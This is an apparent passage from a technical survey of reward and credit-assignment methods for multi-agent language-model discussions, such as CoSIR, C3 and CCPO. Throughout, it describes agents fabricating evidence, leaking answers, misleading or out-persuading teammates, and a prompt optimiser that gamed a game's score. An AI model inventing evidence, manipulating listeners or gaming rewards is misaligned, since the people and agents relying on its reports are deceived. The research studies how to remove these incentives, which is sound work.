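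The new test did not stop the leaks on its own. A 4-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations without the judge's checks, compared with 31% with them. The student's measured gain was almost the same either way, at 23% and 25% of the possible improvement. Leaking no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage it. The comparison uses only one training run for each version.

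### When the speaker does not know the answer

Most peers in a discussion don't start with a solution to explain. The first term can still be used during training, because only the trainer needs the answer key, but the speaker has to find the right answer before it can argue for it. A model that rarely finds the right answer will produce few helpful explanations for the trainer to reward.

Telling a student the answer defeats the purpose of a lesson, but a team of peers that needs one right answer benefits when a listener copies it. However, a listener that accepts answers without reasons risks accepting wrong ones too, which would make it no more accurate than the speaker.

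In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher that must first solve the problem itself. The teacher earns reward for the student's improvement, and a checker with the correct answer blocks any message that reveals it. Some simulated students accept only one style of teaching, which the teacher has to discover. Students averaged 69.0% accuracy with the trained teacher and 48.6% with the untrained one. However, the researchers had removed problems beyond the teacher's ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about a teacher that is confidently wrong.

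The tutor in *The Assistance Dilemma* does not receive the answer either, and the judge's check for false statements offers some protection because it covers what the tutor said as well as what the student learned. In the example discussion, such a check could distinguish message 3 from message 1 if the judge recognised the invented evidence. That is feasible for a step in a calculation but much harder for a claim about something only the speaker saw.

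A speaker that lacks the answer can also help by asking for information. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model to ask users about ambiguous questions, such as which year's figures they want. The reward for a clarifying question is the information gain from the user's reply. A frozen model supplies the probabilities used to calculate this gain, so the measure does not change as the speaker learns. This reward and a second one, for asking only when the user's question is ambiguous, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on questions about financial tables from 0.581 to 0.795. The score measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

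The plausibility penalty is harder to transfer to peers. If speaker and listener have both seen only the question, there is no hidden solution to detect, and the penalty only keeps the speaker's writing close to the listener's. If the speaker has private evidence, the penalty falls on the evidence itself. In the HiddenBench evacuation problem, the other agents needed to hear that a dam was about to release water because they could not have predicted it. A plausible invention would be penalized less than this fact. Peers with partial evidence therefore need a different safeguard, such as the one in Chen and colleagues' information rewards.

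## CoSIR: rewarding messages for the information they give teammates

A trainer can reward agents for sharing private evidence, but not for inventing it, by recording what evidence each agent has and checking every statement against the record. Chen and colleagues did this in October 2026 with CoSIR (Collaboration via Surprisal-based Information Rewards). They trained small models in a simple game where a program has access to every fact and can calculate how much each one helps the team. They then tested whether the learned behavior carried over to tasks without such a program.

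### The rating-table game

A team of two to four agents must choose the best of four options. Each option is rated poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1) on five attributes, such as safety, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Each agent receives a private briefing with some of the 20 ratings. In 45% of the games, the ratings that everyone receives favour a wrong option, and the right one is clearly ahead only when the team combines all the private ratings. These games are a numerical version of the hidden profile used in HiddenBench.

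The agents take turns writing ordinary messages, each of which can state several ratings and make one request. Each listener usually has a 30% chance of missing a message, and nobody learns who missed it. A discussion lasts three to eight rounds, and the agents don't know when it will end. Before each turn, the speaker privately states its preferred option and the total it has calculated for every option. Every agent does the same at the end.

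A parser that combines fixed rules with a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B extracts the ratings and requests from each message. The program then marks each rating as supported if it matches the speaker's briefing or a report the speaker has received. Any other rating is unsupported, even if it is correct.

### What each agent should believe

Chen and colleagues measure the value of a rating with a Bayesian evaluator, a program that calculates how likely each option is to be the best, given the ratings an agent has. It treats all complete tables that fit those ratings as equally likely, leaves out those in which two options tie for first place, and finds the share of the rest in which each option wins. There are about 3.5 billion ways to fill in a table, but the program can calculate the exact shares without listing them.

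For example, suppose a smaller table rates two options, A and B, on safety and cost, and a listener knows none of the ratings. Each option then has a probability of 1/2. If the listener learns that A's safety is good, three ratings remain unknown, which leaves 27 possible tables. A wins in 17 of them, B wins in 4, and the other 6 are ties. Excluding ties, A's probability is 17/21, or 81%.

These probabilities are exact for a randomly filled table but not for the training games, because the evaluator doesn't account for how the program selected those games. An agent that noticed how often the shared ratings are misleading could choose against what they suggest and make better choices than the evaluator would.

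### Rewarding statements that have evidence behind them

Team surprisal is the sum of the agents' surprisals at the correct option:

team surprisal = Σ over agents of −log₂ P(correct option | the agent's information)

The information value of a message is how much it lowers team surprisal. In the example discussion, message 1 (true evidence for A) raises each listener's belief in A from 1/4 to 1/2, so its value is 2 bits. Message 3 (invented evidence for A) also has a value of 2 bits. Message 2 (the misleading case for B) lowers each listener's belief in A to 1/6, so its value is −1.17 bits.

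The measure depends on belief in the correct option because a reward for reducing uncertainty can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong, as Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*. Such a reward would score messages 1 and 2 equally, since both reduce a listener's uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.79.

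If the reward were the information value alone, message 3 would earn as much as message 1, just as it did under the speaking reward in Among Us. Chen and colleagues therefore use different formulas for supported and unsupported statements:

supported: reward = max(v, 0) − 0.01

unsupported: reward = min(v, 0) − 0.01, minus a further 0.04 if the program flags the statement as fabricated

Here v is the information value multiplied by 0.7, to allow for missed messages. If each message in the example consists of one rating, the rewards are:

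| Message | Basis for the statement | Information value (bits) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: true evidence for A | Speaker's briefing | +2 | +1.39 |
| 2: misleading case for B | Speaker's briefing (true) | −1.17 | −0.01 |
| 2: misleading case for B | False report from a teammate, repeated accurately | −1.17 | −0.01 |
| 2: misleading case for B | Invented | −1.17 | −0.87 |
| 3: invented evidence for A | Invented | +2 | −0.05 |

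An agent loses reward for inventing a rating, whether the invention helps or harms the team. In Among Us, by contrast, a speaker can earn reward by inventing evidence for a correct guess. An agent that accurately repeats a teammate's false report receives only the usual penalty for making a statement, since it could not have detected that the report was false.

Supported statements never have a negative information reward, because a true fact can mislead a listener that hasn't yet heard the other facts. Suppose A is the better option in the small table, with a poor safety rating but a good cost rating. A listener that hears about safety first lowers A's probability from 1/2 to 4/21, which raises A's surprisal by 1.39 bits. When the listener then hears about cost, the probability returns to 1/2. Without the minimum of zero, the agent that reported safety would lose 1.39 bits and the agent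 that reported cost would gain them, although the listener needed both facts. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* applies the same minimum to changes in an agent's own belief, which gave the most stable training of the versions tested.

The minimum could also reward a model for misleading teammates before informing them. CoSIR avoids teaching this because it credits each message only for its immediate effect, not for making a later message more valuable. At every turn, the model writes 16 candidate messages, and the program scores them all against the same records before picking one at random to continue the discussion.

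Hu and colleagues made the opposite choice for a model that searches for documents, giving it a negative reward when the retrieved text makes the right answer less likely. They estimate the model's belief by sampling answers with and without the text and grouping those that mean the same thing. The negative reward is reasonable for a model that can learn to search for something better, whereas an agent in CoSIR can only report the ratings it has.

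Repeating a rating that every listener already has doesn't change any beliefs, so the speaker just loses the 0.01. If some listeners missed the rating, repeating it can still earn a reward. An agent can't profit by lying and then correcting itself, because the program scores the correction as if the agent had never sent the false rating.

Several ratings in one message may be worth more or less together than separately. The program therefore calculates the value of the whole message, then divides it among the ratings according to how much the team would lose without each one. Each rating's reward applies only to the tokens that express it, so a made-up claim isn't rewarded for a useful fact in the same message.

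### Rewarding requests before the reply

A question adds nothing to its listeners' information about the table, so its information value is zero. Chen and colleagues instead calculate what a truthful reply would be worth to every agent except the one that gives it:

request reward = P(the teammate speaks again) × min(2, d × value of a truthful reply)

The factor d is 0.3 if the asker has already received a report of that rating and 1 if it hasn't. A reply that would raise team surprisal counts as zero. If one of the listeners in the example discussion asks for the rating in message 1, a truthful reply would be worth 2 bits. If the discussion lasts three to six rounds and the teammate has already spoken in the third, the teammate has a 3/4 chance of another turn, so the request earns 1.5.

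The asker receives this reward immediately, whatever the teammate says. Li and colleagues' reward for clarifying questions depends on the actual reply, which they can rely on because it comes from a fixed model that knows the user's intention. In CoSIR the teammates are still learning, so if the reward depended on their replies, an agent could lose credit for a good question because a teammate ignored it or made up an answer.

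Asking for the same rating again earns nothing while the first request is pending. An agent loses 0.10 for asking for something that is in its own briefing or that no teammate can provide, and the same amount for leaving a question unanswered when it has the answer. Making up a reply would also close the request, but the agent would lose at least 0.05, compared with at most 0.01 for a true reply. The models seldom asked useful questions early in training, so the researchers added a few demonstrations at points where the evaluator judged a question to be the best move.

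### Rewarding answers that fit the evidence

The last reward is for the private answers:

answer reward = P(chosen option | the agent's information) + share of totals calculated correctly

The reward doesn't depend on which option is correct. A listener that has read the misleading case for B earns 1/2 for choosing B and 1/6 for choosing A, even though A is right. The aim is to reward an agent for following its evidence and give it nothing extra for a lucky guess.

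*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to single agents that must decide when they know enough to answer. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. If two cups remain possible, choosing one of them earns the same low score whether or not the object is there. On three benchmarks, the share of episodes in which agents answered with sufficient evidence rose after training from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12%, and from 36% to 74%. Training on the final answer alone lowered accuracy on average.

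As a side effect, CoSIR's answer reward encourages agents to believe their teammates. The evaluator accepts every report as true unless it contradicts the listener's own briefing or a more recent report, so a listener gets the same reward for acting on invented evidence as on true evidence. CoSIR relies on the speaking reward to keep those teammates honest. This makes sense for a team of identical copies with a shared goal, but it gives a listener no practice in doubting a source.

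### An ideal evaluator and a live listener

The evaluator sees only the extracted ratings, so confident or emotional wording cannot raise a message's value. "B is clearly the best choice" gets no reward because it states no rating. If the reward were based on a live listener's belief, such wording could affect it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges of mathematical solutions and found that persuasive language often led them to give wrong solutions higher scores. Combining several rhetorical techniques increased the effect. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that a model that consults others before deciding often gives more weight to their influence than to its own reasoning.

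The evaluator also has abilities that real listeners lack, so it can overvalue a message. Chu and Shen gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a complete, compactly encoded table of 1,024 entries and asked about one of them. The model answered correctly in only 22 of 25 cases, even though the table always contained the answer. With eight times as much room for reasoning, it got all 25 right. An ideal evaluator would have given the message full value in both conditions.

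Irrelevant text is also a problem for real listeners. CoSIR's penalty for a true rating that helps nobody is only 0.01. Using *TeamGym*, a set of team problems built from real documents, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant text can do much more harm than that. In one test on tax problems, some participants had long source documents but none of the necessary facts. The final decision was right 21.2% of the time with their messages in the transcript and 68.9% of the time without them.

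The evaluator also gives no credit for reasoning. It combines facts perfectly by itself, so an agent that explains what two ratings imply together gets no reward for the explanation. Live listeners do benefit from such help. When Park and colleagues added correct inferences, but no new facts, to the transcripts of other TeamGym discussions, success rose by 5.7 to 17.7 percentage points, depending on the models. CoSIR's answer reward reduces the gap between listeners and the evaluator by training listeners to draw the conclusions that the evaluator would.

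### Transfer to seven unfamiliar tasks

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B for three rounds of 60 games each, which took about 15 hours per model. They then tested the models on seven tasks that have no rating tables. These were HiddenBench, SILO-BENCH (calculations on data divided among agents), SplitQA (questions that require facts from two agents' documents), MathChat (mathematics with a simulated user that runs tools), BenchForm (answering under peer pressure) and two other coordination tasks, Einstein Puzzles and Collaboration Tax.

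The researchers compared CoSIR with two prompting methods. In the Theory of Mind method, an agent writes a private note about its teammates' beliefs before it speaks. In TalkHier, an agent drafts a message, gets a review and revises the draft. For a third comparison, the researchers trained the model in the same game but rewarded it only for the team's final result. The table shows how much the sum of the seven scores, each out of 100, changed relative to the untrained model.

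| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of Mind | +1.57 | −13.95 | −19.55 |
| TalkHier | +12.06 | −11.42 | −4.50 |
| Outcome reward | +11.12 | +1.74 | +3.06 |
| CoSIR | +31.85 | +24.70 | +27.92 |

CoSIR improved every model on every task, by about four points on average. For each model, its lead over the outcome reward is roughly four times the standard error, calculated from four test runs. Those runs appear to repeat only the testing, so another training run could give a different result.

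The gains vary considerably by task. On HiddenBench, which most resembles the training game, Qwen3-8B rose from 64.2% to 75.0%, but Gemma did slightly better with the outcome reward (41.2%) than with CoSIR (40.0%). On SplitQA, Qwen3-4B rose from 57.5% to 57.9%, which is one more right answer in 280 attempts. On BenchForm, CoSIR added only 0.6 to 3.3 points, and TalkHier did better with all three models. One would expect weak results on BenchForm because CoSIR's training gives listeners little reason to resist their peers.

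The comparison with the outcome reward favours CoSIR partly because CoSIR provides far more feedback. In a four-agent game, the program scores up to 192 candidate messages over three rounds or 384 over six, whereas the outcome reward gives a single result for the whole discussion. The comparison is strong evidence that CoSIR learns faster, but it covers only 180 games, so it doesn't show how well agents trained on the outcome reward would do with more training. The researchers also didn't remove the safeguards one at a time, so we can't tell which of them matter.

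Chen and colleagues also didn't compare CoSIR with a rule that agents must disclose all their facts in the first message. That rule had worked well on HiddenBench without any training. CoSIR may still be useful when agents have too much information to share it all, but its training briefings are short enough to share in full.

### More disclosure, just as much repetition

The trained agents shared more of what they knew. On HiddenBench, the proportion of their private facts that they stated rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. These figures probably miss some paraphrases, because a fact counted only if at least 60% of its content words appeared in the message. Qwen3-8B also shared facts earlier, disclosing 69.0% of them in the first message, up from 61.1%.

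On SILO-BENCH, agents listed their raw data more often after training, which made errors easier to find. In one example, four agents had to count how often the word "delta" appeared in their separate lists. Before training, they exchanged only counts, one of which was wrong, and all answered 18. After training, one agent still reported a count of zero but also listed its words, two of which were "delta". A teammate noticed the mistake, and the team reached the correct total of 5. Chu and Shen provide more systematic evidence for sharing facts instead of conclusions. In 60 cases where agents had to judge whether a product met an order's requirements, combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44, while passing on the underlying specifications gave it in all 60.

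Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini look for 14 types of failure in conversations from three of the tasks. Several became less common:

| Failure | Before training (% of conversations) | After training (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring teammates' input | 26.3 | 22.8 |
| Proceeding without needed clarification | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| Missing or incomplete checks | 51.3 | 45.9 |
| Withholding information | 18.5 | 18.7 |
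| Repeating steps | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| Not recognising when to stop | 18.5 | 22.4 |

Agents disclosed more facts, but the judge found withholding in as many conversations as before. Both can be true because a team can share more facts overall and still leave out an important one. Repetition also persisted, which is less surprising. The penalty of 0.01 is tiny compared with a reward of 1 or 2 bits, and repetition sometimes helps in the training game because listeners miss messages.

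None of these measures counts invented evidence. The training removes the incentive to fabricate ratings, but the experiments don't show whether agents fabricate less on other tasks. In one encouraging SplitQA case, an agent made up a link between a singer and an album before training, but reported the fact from its document afterward.

### Tasks without a complete table

CoSIR's main limit, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that its rewards require a world with known facts and an evaluator that can calculate their value. For most questions, nobody can list all the possible states of the world, let alone count those in which each answer is right.

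The evidence check should be easier to adapt than the measure of value, because a trainer who gives each agent its documents already has a record of what the agent could know. Comparing ordinary sentences with that record is less reliable than matching ratings, but it doesn't require a model of the whole world. To measure value, a trainer could use a frozen language model's confidence in the correct answer, as Li and colleagues do for clarifying questions. The reward would then depend again on how a model responds to the message, so persuasive wording could raise it.

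TeamGym offers a partial alternative. For each problem, Park and colleagues identify a minimal set of facts that together support the correct decision. Language models check that the full set is sufficient and that the decision becomes uncertain if any one fact is missing. The method works on contracts, financial filings, medical papers and computer code. A trainer could reward an agent for passing on one of these facts, although the set doesn't show how useful each fact is to a particular listener.

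Agents working with real documents also have to find the relevant facts in a long text. Across eight models, dividing the necessary facts among several agents lowered success by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. Making the agents find those facts in their source documents lowered it by another 19.9 points. CoSIR gives agents no practice at this because its briefings contain only ratings.

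Park and colleagues used TeamGym to train models on a score for the final decision alone, but the models' communication still changed. On 40 financial problems kept out of training, the share of discussions in which every participant spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%, and the average score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%. But the extra participation didn't bring out more of the necessary facts. In another experiment, a coordinator trained on commercial contracts learned to question every participant. It did the same with merger agreements, but its score on them barely changed, from 5.1% to 5.6%.

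## Crediting a message by comparing outcomes with and without it

A trainer who cannot build an evaluator like CoSIR's can measure a message's value by removing or replacing it, rerunning the rest of the discussion, and comparing the team's results. The trainer then rewards the speaker for the difference. This method only needs a check on the final answer. The 2019 influence reward also used a counterfactual, but it measured the change in the listener's behaviour.

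Suppose the listeners in the example discussion decide the team's answer by voting, each for the option it rates most probable. Without a message, both vote for B and the team scores 0. Message 1 (true evidence for A) and message 3 (invented evidence for A) both raise the score to 1, so each earns 1. Message 2 (the misleading case for B) earns 0 because the team was already wrong. Replay would penalise message 2 only if it changed the result, for example by making the listeners reject true evidence later. This method therefore never rewards misleading the team, but it still rewards inventing evidence for the right answer.

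### Replaying the discussion from one message

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind CoSIR) introduced a replay method called C3. Among the 84 works in Zhang's survey of May 2026, it is the only one that explicitly estimates the counterfactual value of single messages. The trainer keeps the transcript up to a chosen point, has the speaker write several alternative messages, and lets the later agents finish the discussion one or more times after each. With equal numbers of continuations,

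value of a message = average final reward over its continuations

credit = value of the message − average value of the other alternatives

If the alternatives are the three messages in the example, messages 1 and 3 each get 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and message 2 gets 0 − 1 = −1. Message 2 did no worse than silence, but it did worse than the other messages the speaker might have sent.

This credit is unbiased. The average outcome over continuations from a message equals, in expectation, the message's true value. The alternative messages are sampled independently from the same model at the same point, so their average outcome estimates the value of a typical message. The message itself is excluded from that average so that its own lucky or unlucky results don't affect the estimate. The proof requires the transcript to record everything that affects the later agents. The trainer can resample a random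 component, such as a noisy tool, but the comparison is invalid if later agents depend on hidden memory or on a website that has changed since the first run.

Replay can require fewer messages than running separate discussions. Chen and colleagues used C3 to train a Reasoner, which writes a plan, and an Actor, which writes the solution. For each problem, C3 generated two plans and four solutions to each plan, for a total of 10 messages. Eight separate discussions would take 16. If three solutions to one plan are right and one solution to the other is right, the plans get credits of +0.5 and −0.5. C3 also uses the same eight solutions to train the Actor.

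The table compares C3 with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a discussion the same score, and MAPPO, which uses a trained network (a critic) to predict rewards. All three started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method | MATH500, 512-token limit | Average of four benchmarks, 2,048-token limit | Training tokens, 2,048-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 63.0 | – |
| Critic (MAPPO) | 69.3 | 64.2 | 192 million |
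| Shared score (MAGRPO) | 74.5 | 64.0 | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8 | 65.3 | 120 million |

C3's lead on MATH500 is large and holds across five training runs, but part of it may come from learning to fit solutions into 512 tokens, since the untrained model scored 88.5 with the longer limit. With that longer limit, C3 led by only about one point, in a single training run per method. The shared-score model also broke down late in its run. The table gives its accuracy before the breakdown, but its token count includes the overlong responses that followed.

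C3's estimates were much more accurate than a critic's. With four continuations per message, its rankings correlated at 0.69 with rankings from 16 fresh continuations, close to the 0.73 correlation between rankings from two such sets of 16. The rankings of a critic trained on the same discussions correlated at 0.29.

Messages are harder to credit in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and used each half to rank the alternative opening messages. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, and different restatements are about equally useful. Crediting every message in that chain would take 160 continuations per problem, with four alternatives per message and four continuations per alternative.

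Repeating the comparison matters because a model can give different answers to the same input. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) had a model read five messages and answer a question, then repeated the test with each message removed in turn. Two runs on identical input gave different answers about 2% of the time for a Gemma model and 7% for gpt-oss, so a single replay can credit a message for a change that happened by chance.

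Their results also show that replay can detect helpful messages with wrong answers, which an answer check cannot. In one engineering problem, all five messages gave wrong answers, but one contained a formula that led to the right value. The reader succeeded in 13 of 40 attempts with all five messages and in none of 20 without the formula message. When the researchers removed a different message, the reader succeeded in 19 of 20. In fresh tests with Gemma, 34 of 73 wrong-answer messages that had seemed helpful passed again, while chance would explain at most about 21. The evidence was weaker for gpt-oss and depended on the benchmark. Park and colleagues designed MAPoRL's β₀ bonus to encourage such useful errors, and replay can reward them without rewarding harmful ones.

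### Removing an agent

Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO) compares the team with a smaller team. Li and colleagues applied it to the Thinker and Solver pairs described earlier, in which the Solver reads the Thinker's reasoning:

Thinker's credit = team's reward − reward when the Solver answers alone

When the task reward is either 0 or 1, the Thinker gets +1 if it turns a failure into a success, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the result is the same either way. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's reward instead combines the joint and solo results, with more weight on the joint result when the Thinker has been helpful. Four joint attempts at a problem take eight responses, and the Solver's four solo attempts bring the total to twelve, an increase of 50%.

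With GRPO, all four models tested scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher on MATH500 when trained with CCPO than with a shared reward. Other results were mixed. On AMC23, a smaller mathematics test, three models scored 10 to 15 points higher with CCPO and one scored 12.5 lower. With another optimiser, one model scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500 with CCPO and another scored 1.4 higher. These are single training runs, and the comparisons don't adjust for CCPO's extra computation.

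The gains may be modest because GRPO already removes most of what CCPO subtracts. The Solver's solo attempts don't depend on the Thinker's message, so subtracting their outcomes lowers the Thinker's score by the same amount, on average, for every attempt at a problem. GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels this shift and leaves only random differences between solo attempts. If all four pairs solve a problem, a shared reward gives no training signal, but CCPO gives higher scores to the Thinker's messages in pairs whose solo attempt happened to fail.

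Chen and colleagues make the related criticism that removing an agent measures the value of its presence rather than of the particular message it sent, because later agents then read a prompt with a gap in it. This shifts the credit for every alternative message at that point by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change, but credits for different agents are no longer comparable. In 150 tests on a three-agent team, the shift was close to zero on average but typically between 0.1 and 0.2 in either direction, on a scale where success is worth 1.

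### The bias in paying only the winner

In systems where several agents propose answers and a router selects one, the simplest way to assign credit is to reward only the selected agent. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that this winner-take-all rule is biased.

Let Uᵢ be the reward that agent i can expect from having a right answer selected. The router selects exactly one answer, so the team's expected reward is

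J = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

An agent's training should follow the effect of its behaviour on J, but winner-take-all makes it follow the effect on Uᵢ. The difference is

bias = change in Uᵢ − change in J = −(change in the competitors' total)

The agent therefore receives credit for whatever reward it takes from its competitors. The bias disappears if the router ignores what the agent writes, because the agent then cannot affect any agent's chance of being selected.

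In an example from the paper, the router selects agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.2. Agent 1's contribution is the team's expected reward with both agents minus its expected reward with agent 2 alone.

| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Winner-take-all pay for agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Amount taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
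| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, the pay equals the contribution plus the amount taken.

The same problem affects rewards for being followed, because a listener that chooses which speaker to believe acts as a router. Suppose one speaker is right 60% of the time and its rival 90%, and the listener follows the first speaker 20% of the time. If that speaker learns to sound more convincing and the listener follows it 80% of the time, its expected reward for being followed when right rises from 0.12 to 0.48. The listener's accuracy falls from 84% to 66%, because the rival loses 0.54 in expected reward while the speaker gains only 0.36. Rewarding speakers only for correct answers is therefore not enough when they compete for attention. If the speaker were also rewarded for wrong answers, its expected reward would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, giving it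 an even stronger incentive to be convincing.

### Learning contributions from ordinary training data

Ben-Gal and Tong also show how to estimate contributions without generating anything extra. They train a predictor q on the team's past attempts, hiding a random selection of the agents' outputs each time. The predictor learns to minimise

(team's reward − q(visible outputs))²

The training signal for an agent is then

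team's reward − q(outputs of the other agents)

The prediction doesn't depend on what the agent wrote, so subtracting it cannot change which of the agent's messages is best. Even a poor predictor leaves the average update correct, and a good one makes individual updates less noisy. The same reasoning applies to C3's comparison with alternatives and to the Thinker's credit in CCPO before Li and colleagues rescale it. All of these signals give the same average update as the shared reward, so their advantage is that they can speed up learning.

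Noise matters more in larger teams, because a shared reward also varies with chance in what every other agent does. A contribution signal instead estimates what the router would have earned without the agent. For one of the agents' roles, this signal had 41% as much noise as the shared reward with three agents and 9% as much with nine. Only the selected answer receives a grade, so the trainer estimates the quality of the others from how many answers agree with them, then corrects these estimates using the grades it has.

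The training results on GSM8K follow the same pattern. With three agents, training on contribution signals raised accuracy by 3.3 to 3.4 points, while training on the shared reward raised it by 4.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. With nine agents, the agent trained on its contribution beat its copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). At one of the higher learning rates, four of ten agents trained on the shared reward lost more than five points of accuracy, while none trained on the contribution signal did.

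Winner-take-all also did well in the nine-agent test. It lost to the contribution signal in 21 of 30 comparisons, a margin that could be due to chance. However, the router in that test selected answers at random, which removes the bias. In eight small simulated systems where the router responded to the answers, winner-take-all always ended below the shared reward. The language model agents also never read one another's answers, so the nine-agent test provides little evidence about discussion.

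### When two agents hold the same fact

Suppose two agents both know the one fact that a team needs. If either is removed, the other still supplies it, so both earn 0 even though the team would fail if both were removed. C3 has the same problem, because all of one agent's alternatives lead to success as long as the other shares the fact. The credits are too large when each agent holds one of two necessary facts, like the river and the dam in the HiddenBench evacuation problem. Removing either agent then lowers the team's score from 1 to 0, so the credits add up to 2 for a score of 1. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when agents interact in these ways, no set of fixed credits, one per agent, can add up to the right value for every possible group.

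An agent's Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, is the average amount it adds to the team's reward across every order in which the agents could join. If two agents supply the same fact, each adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second. If they supply two different facts that are both necessary, each adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second. Each agent's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing them one at a time gives each no credit, whereas their Shapley values are 14/3 each. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that attempts following the same line of reasoning also receive equal shares of the credit.

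Calculating exact Shapley values requires the result of every possible group of agents, which means 1,024 groups for ten agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reduces the computation by calculating credit for only a fraction of the agents in each run and giving the rest zero. Averaging over groups can also make credit less precise. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), simple removal identified decisive turns better than an approximate Shapley value, which consistently credited routine behaviour such as summarising peers' comments.

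The calculation is much easier when the team's output is a list of findings. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a group's value as the combined score of its members' claims, so a trainer can evaluate any group without running the discussion again. Suppose each true claim earns one point and each false one loses c points. Agents that report the same true finding share the point, and agents that make the same false claim share the penalty. Reporting a claim raises the team's expected score if the claim's probability of being true is above c/(1 + c), which is 1/2 when c is 1. With no penalty, even a wild guess is worth reporting. The penalty discourages invented claims, but scoring requires an answer key that covers every claim, not just the final answer.

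Giving a duplicate message no credit in training isn't necessarily a mistake, since the team would have lost nothing without it. But if agents are penalized for sending messages, each does better by staying silent while the other speaks, and two copies of the same model may both stay silent. Unreliable communication reduces this risk. If a listener misses 30% of messages, as in CoSIR's training game, a second copy of a fact raises the chance that the listener receives it from 70% to 91%, so comparing outcomes with and without either copy would give that copy a credit of 0.21.

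### Evidence that costs its finder

Agents have a stronger reason to hold back when finding evidence lowers their own reward and mainly helps someone else. Economists call this moral hazard when others cannot see whether the agent made the effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests it in a game in which each of two agents must choose among several options, one of them secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which option is unsafe. To do so, it must give up a task worth 0.35 and incur a query cost, usually 0.10. It can then post a warning.

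In one experiment, a query ensured a team success worth 1 in total, and Malenfant varied the querying agent's share. If the query costs the agent 0.45 and its share is 40%, it loses 0.05 by querying, while the group gains 0.55. At that cost, a purely self-interested agent should query only when its share exceeds 45%. Across nine query costs, GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when its share was just below the predicted threshold and always did when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 queried in 46% and 98%, respectively, of the cases where it was against their own interest, although both understood the payoffs. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss but prioritized preventing the unsafe choice.

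Replay can remove the conflict by crediting the agent with the whole difference it makes, in this case 0.55. The economist Bengt Holmström showed that a team that divides its income among its members generally cannot do this when effort is hidden, because the shares must add up to the income, a constraint that training rewards don't have.

Malenfant's replay method, CREDIT, optimises the agents' prompts and leaves the model weights unchanged. Malenfant developed it in response to the failure of GEPA, a prompt optimiser that used only the game score. With GEPA, Muse Spark 1.1's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. The most attractive option in the game was always unsafe, so GEPA produced prompts that instructed the agents to choose the second most attractive. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of attractiveness,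 and to zero when the least attractive option was unsafe.

CREDIT replays each episode in four versions that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearance works in all of them. For each version, it calculates

value of querying = score with the query − best score without it

The agent receives credit only if it queries in every version. Its credit is the smallest of the four values, or zero if that value is negative. With the resulting prompts, Muse queried every time and succeeded in every episode, wherever the unsafe option was. OLMo-7B queried 99% of the time and succeeded in 42% of episodes in the original game, compared with 3% under GEPA. Its remaining failures came from not passing on the information or not using it. The replay formula alone does not explain the improvement, because CREDIT also optimises querying, warning and the final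 choice in separate stages before combining them.

The optimised prompts also led agents to request information they didn't need. When the least attractive option was the unsafe one, an agent could choose the most attractive option without querying. Muse still queried every time, although the query improved on the best replay without it in only 7% of cases.

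## Persuaders rewarded for agreement alone

Replay requires a check on the team's final answer, whereas a persuasion reward requires only a position for the speaker to defend. Suppose the speaker in the example discussion earns the change in the listeners' total belief in its assigned answer:

| Message | Speaker must argue for A | Speaker must argue for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1: true evidence for A | +0.5 | −0.17 |
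| 2: misleading case for B | −0.17 | +0.5 |
| 3: invented evidence for A | +0.5 | −0.17 |

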